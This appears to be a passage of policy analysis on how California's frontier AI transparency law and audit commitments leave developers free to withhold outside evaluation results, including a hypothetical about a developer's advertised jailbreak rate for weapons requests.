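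California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could meet the last requirement by naming an evaluator and describing its role, without publishing a finding it disagreed with. The law does not require an outside audit, and the publication requirement covers the developer's own assessments, not tests that unaffiliated outsiders run after launch.

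Nothing in the code, the California law or the audit commitments as announced requires a developer to publish an outside result that contradicts its own. The California law comes closest, though indirectly, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer might break that rule if it kept advertising a near-zero jailbreak rate for weapons requests after an outsider had privately shown it a reliable attack. It could reply that the rate was accurate for the attacks it had tested, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
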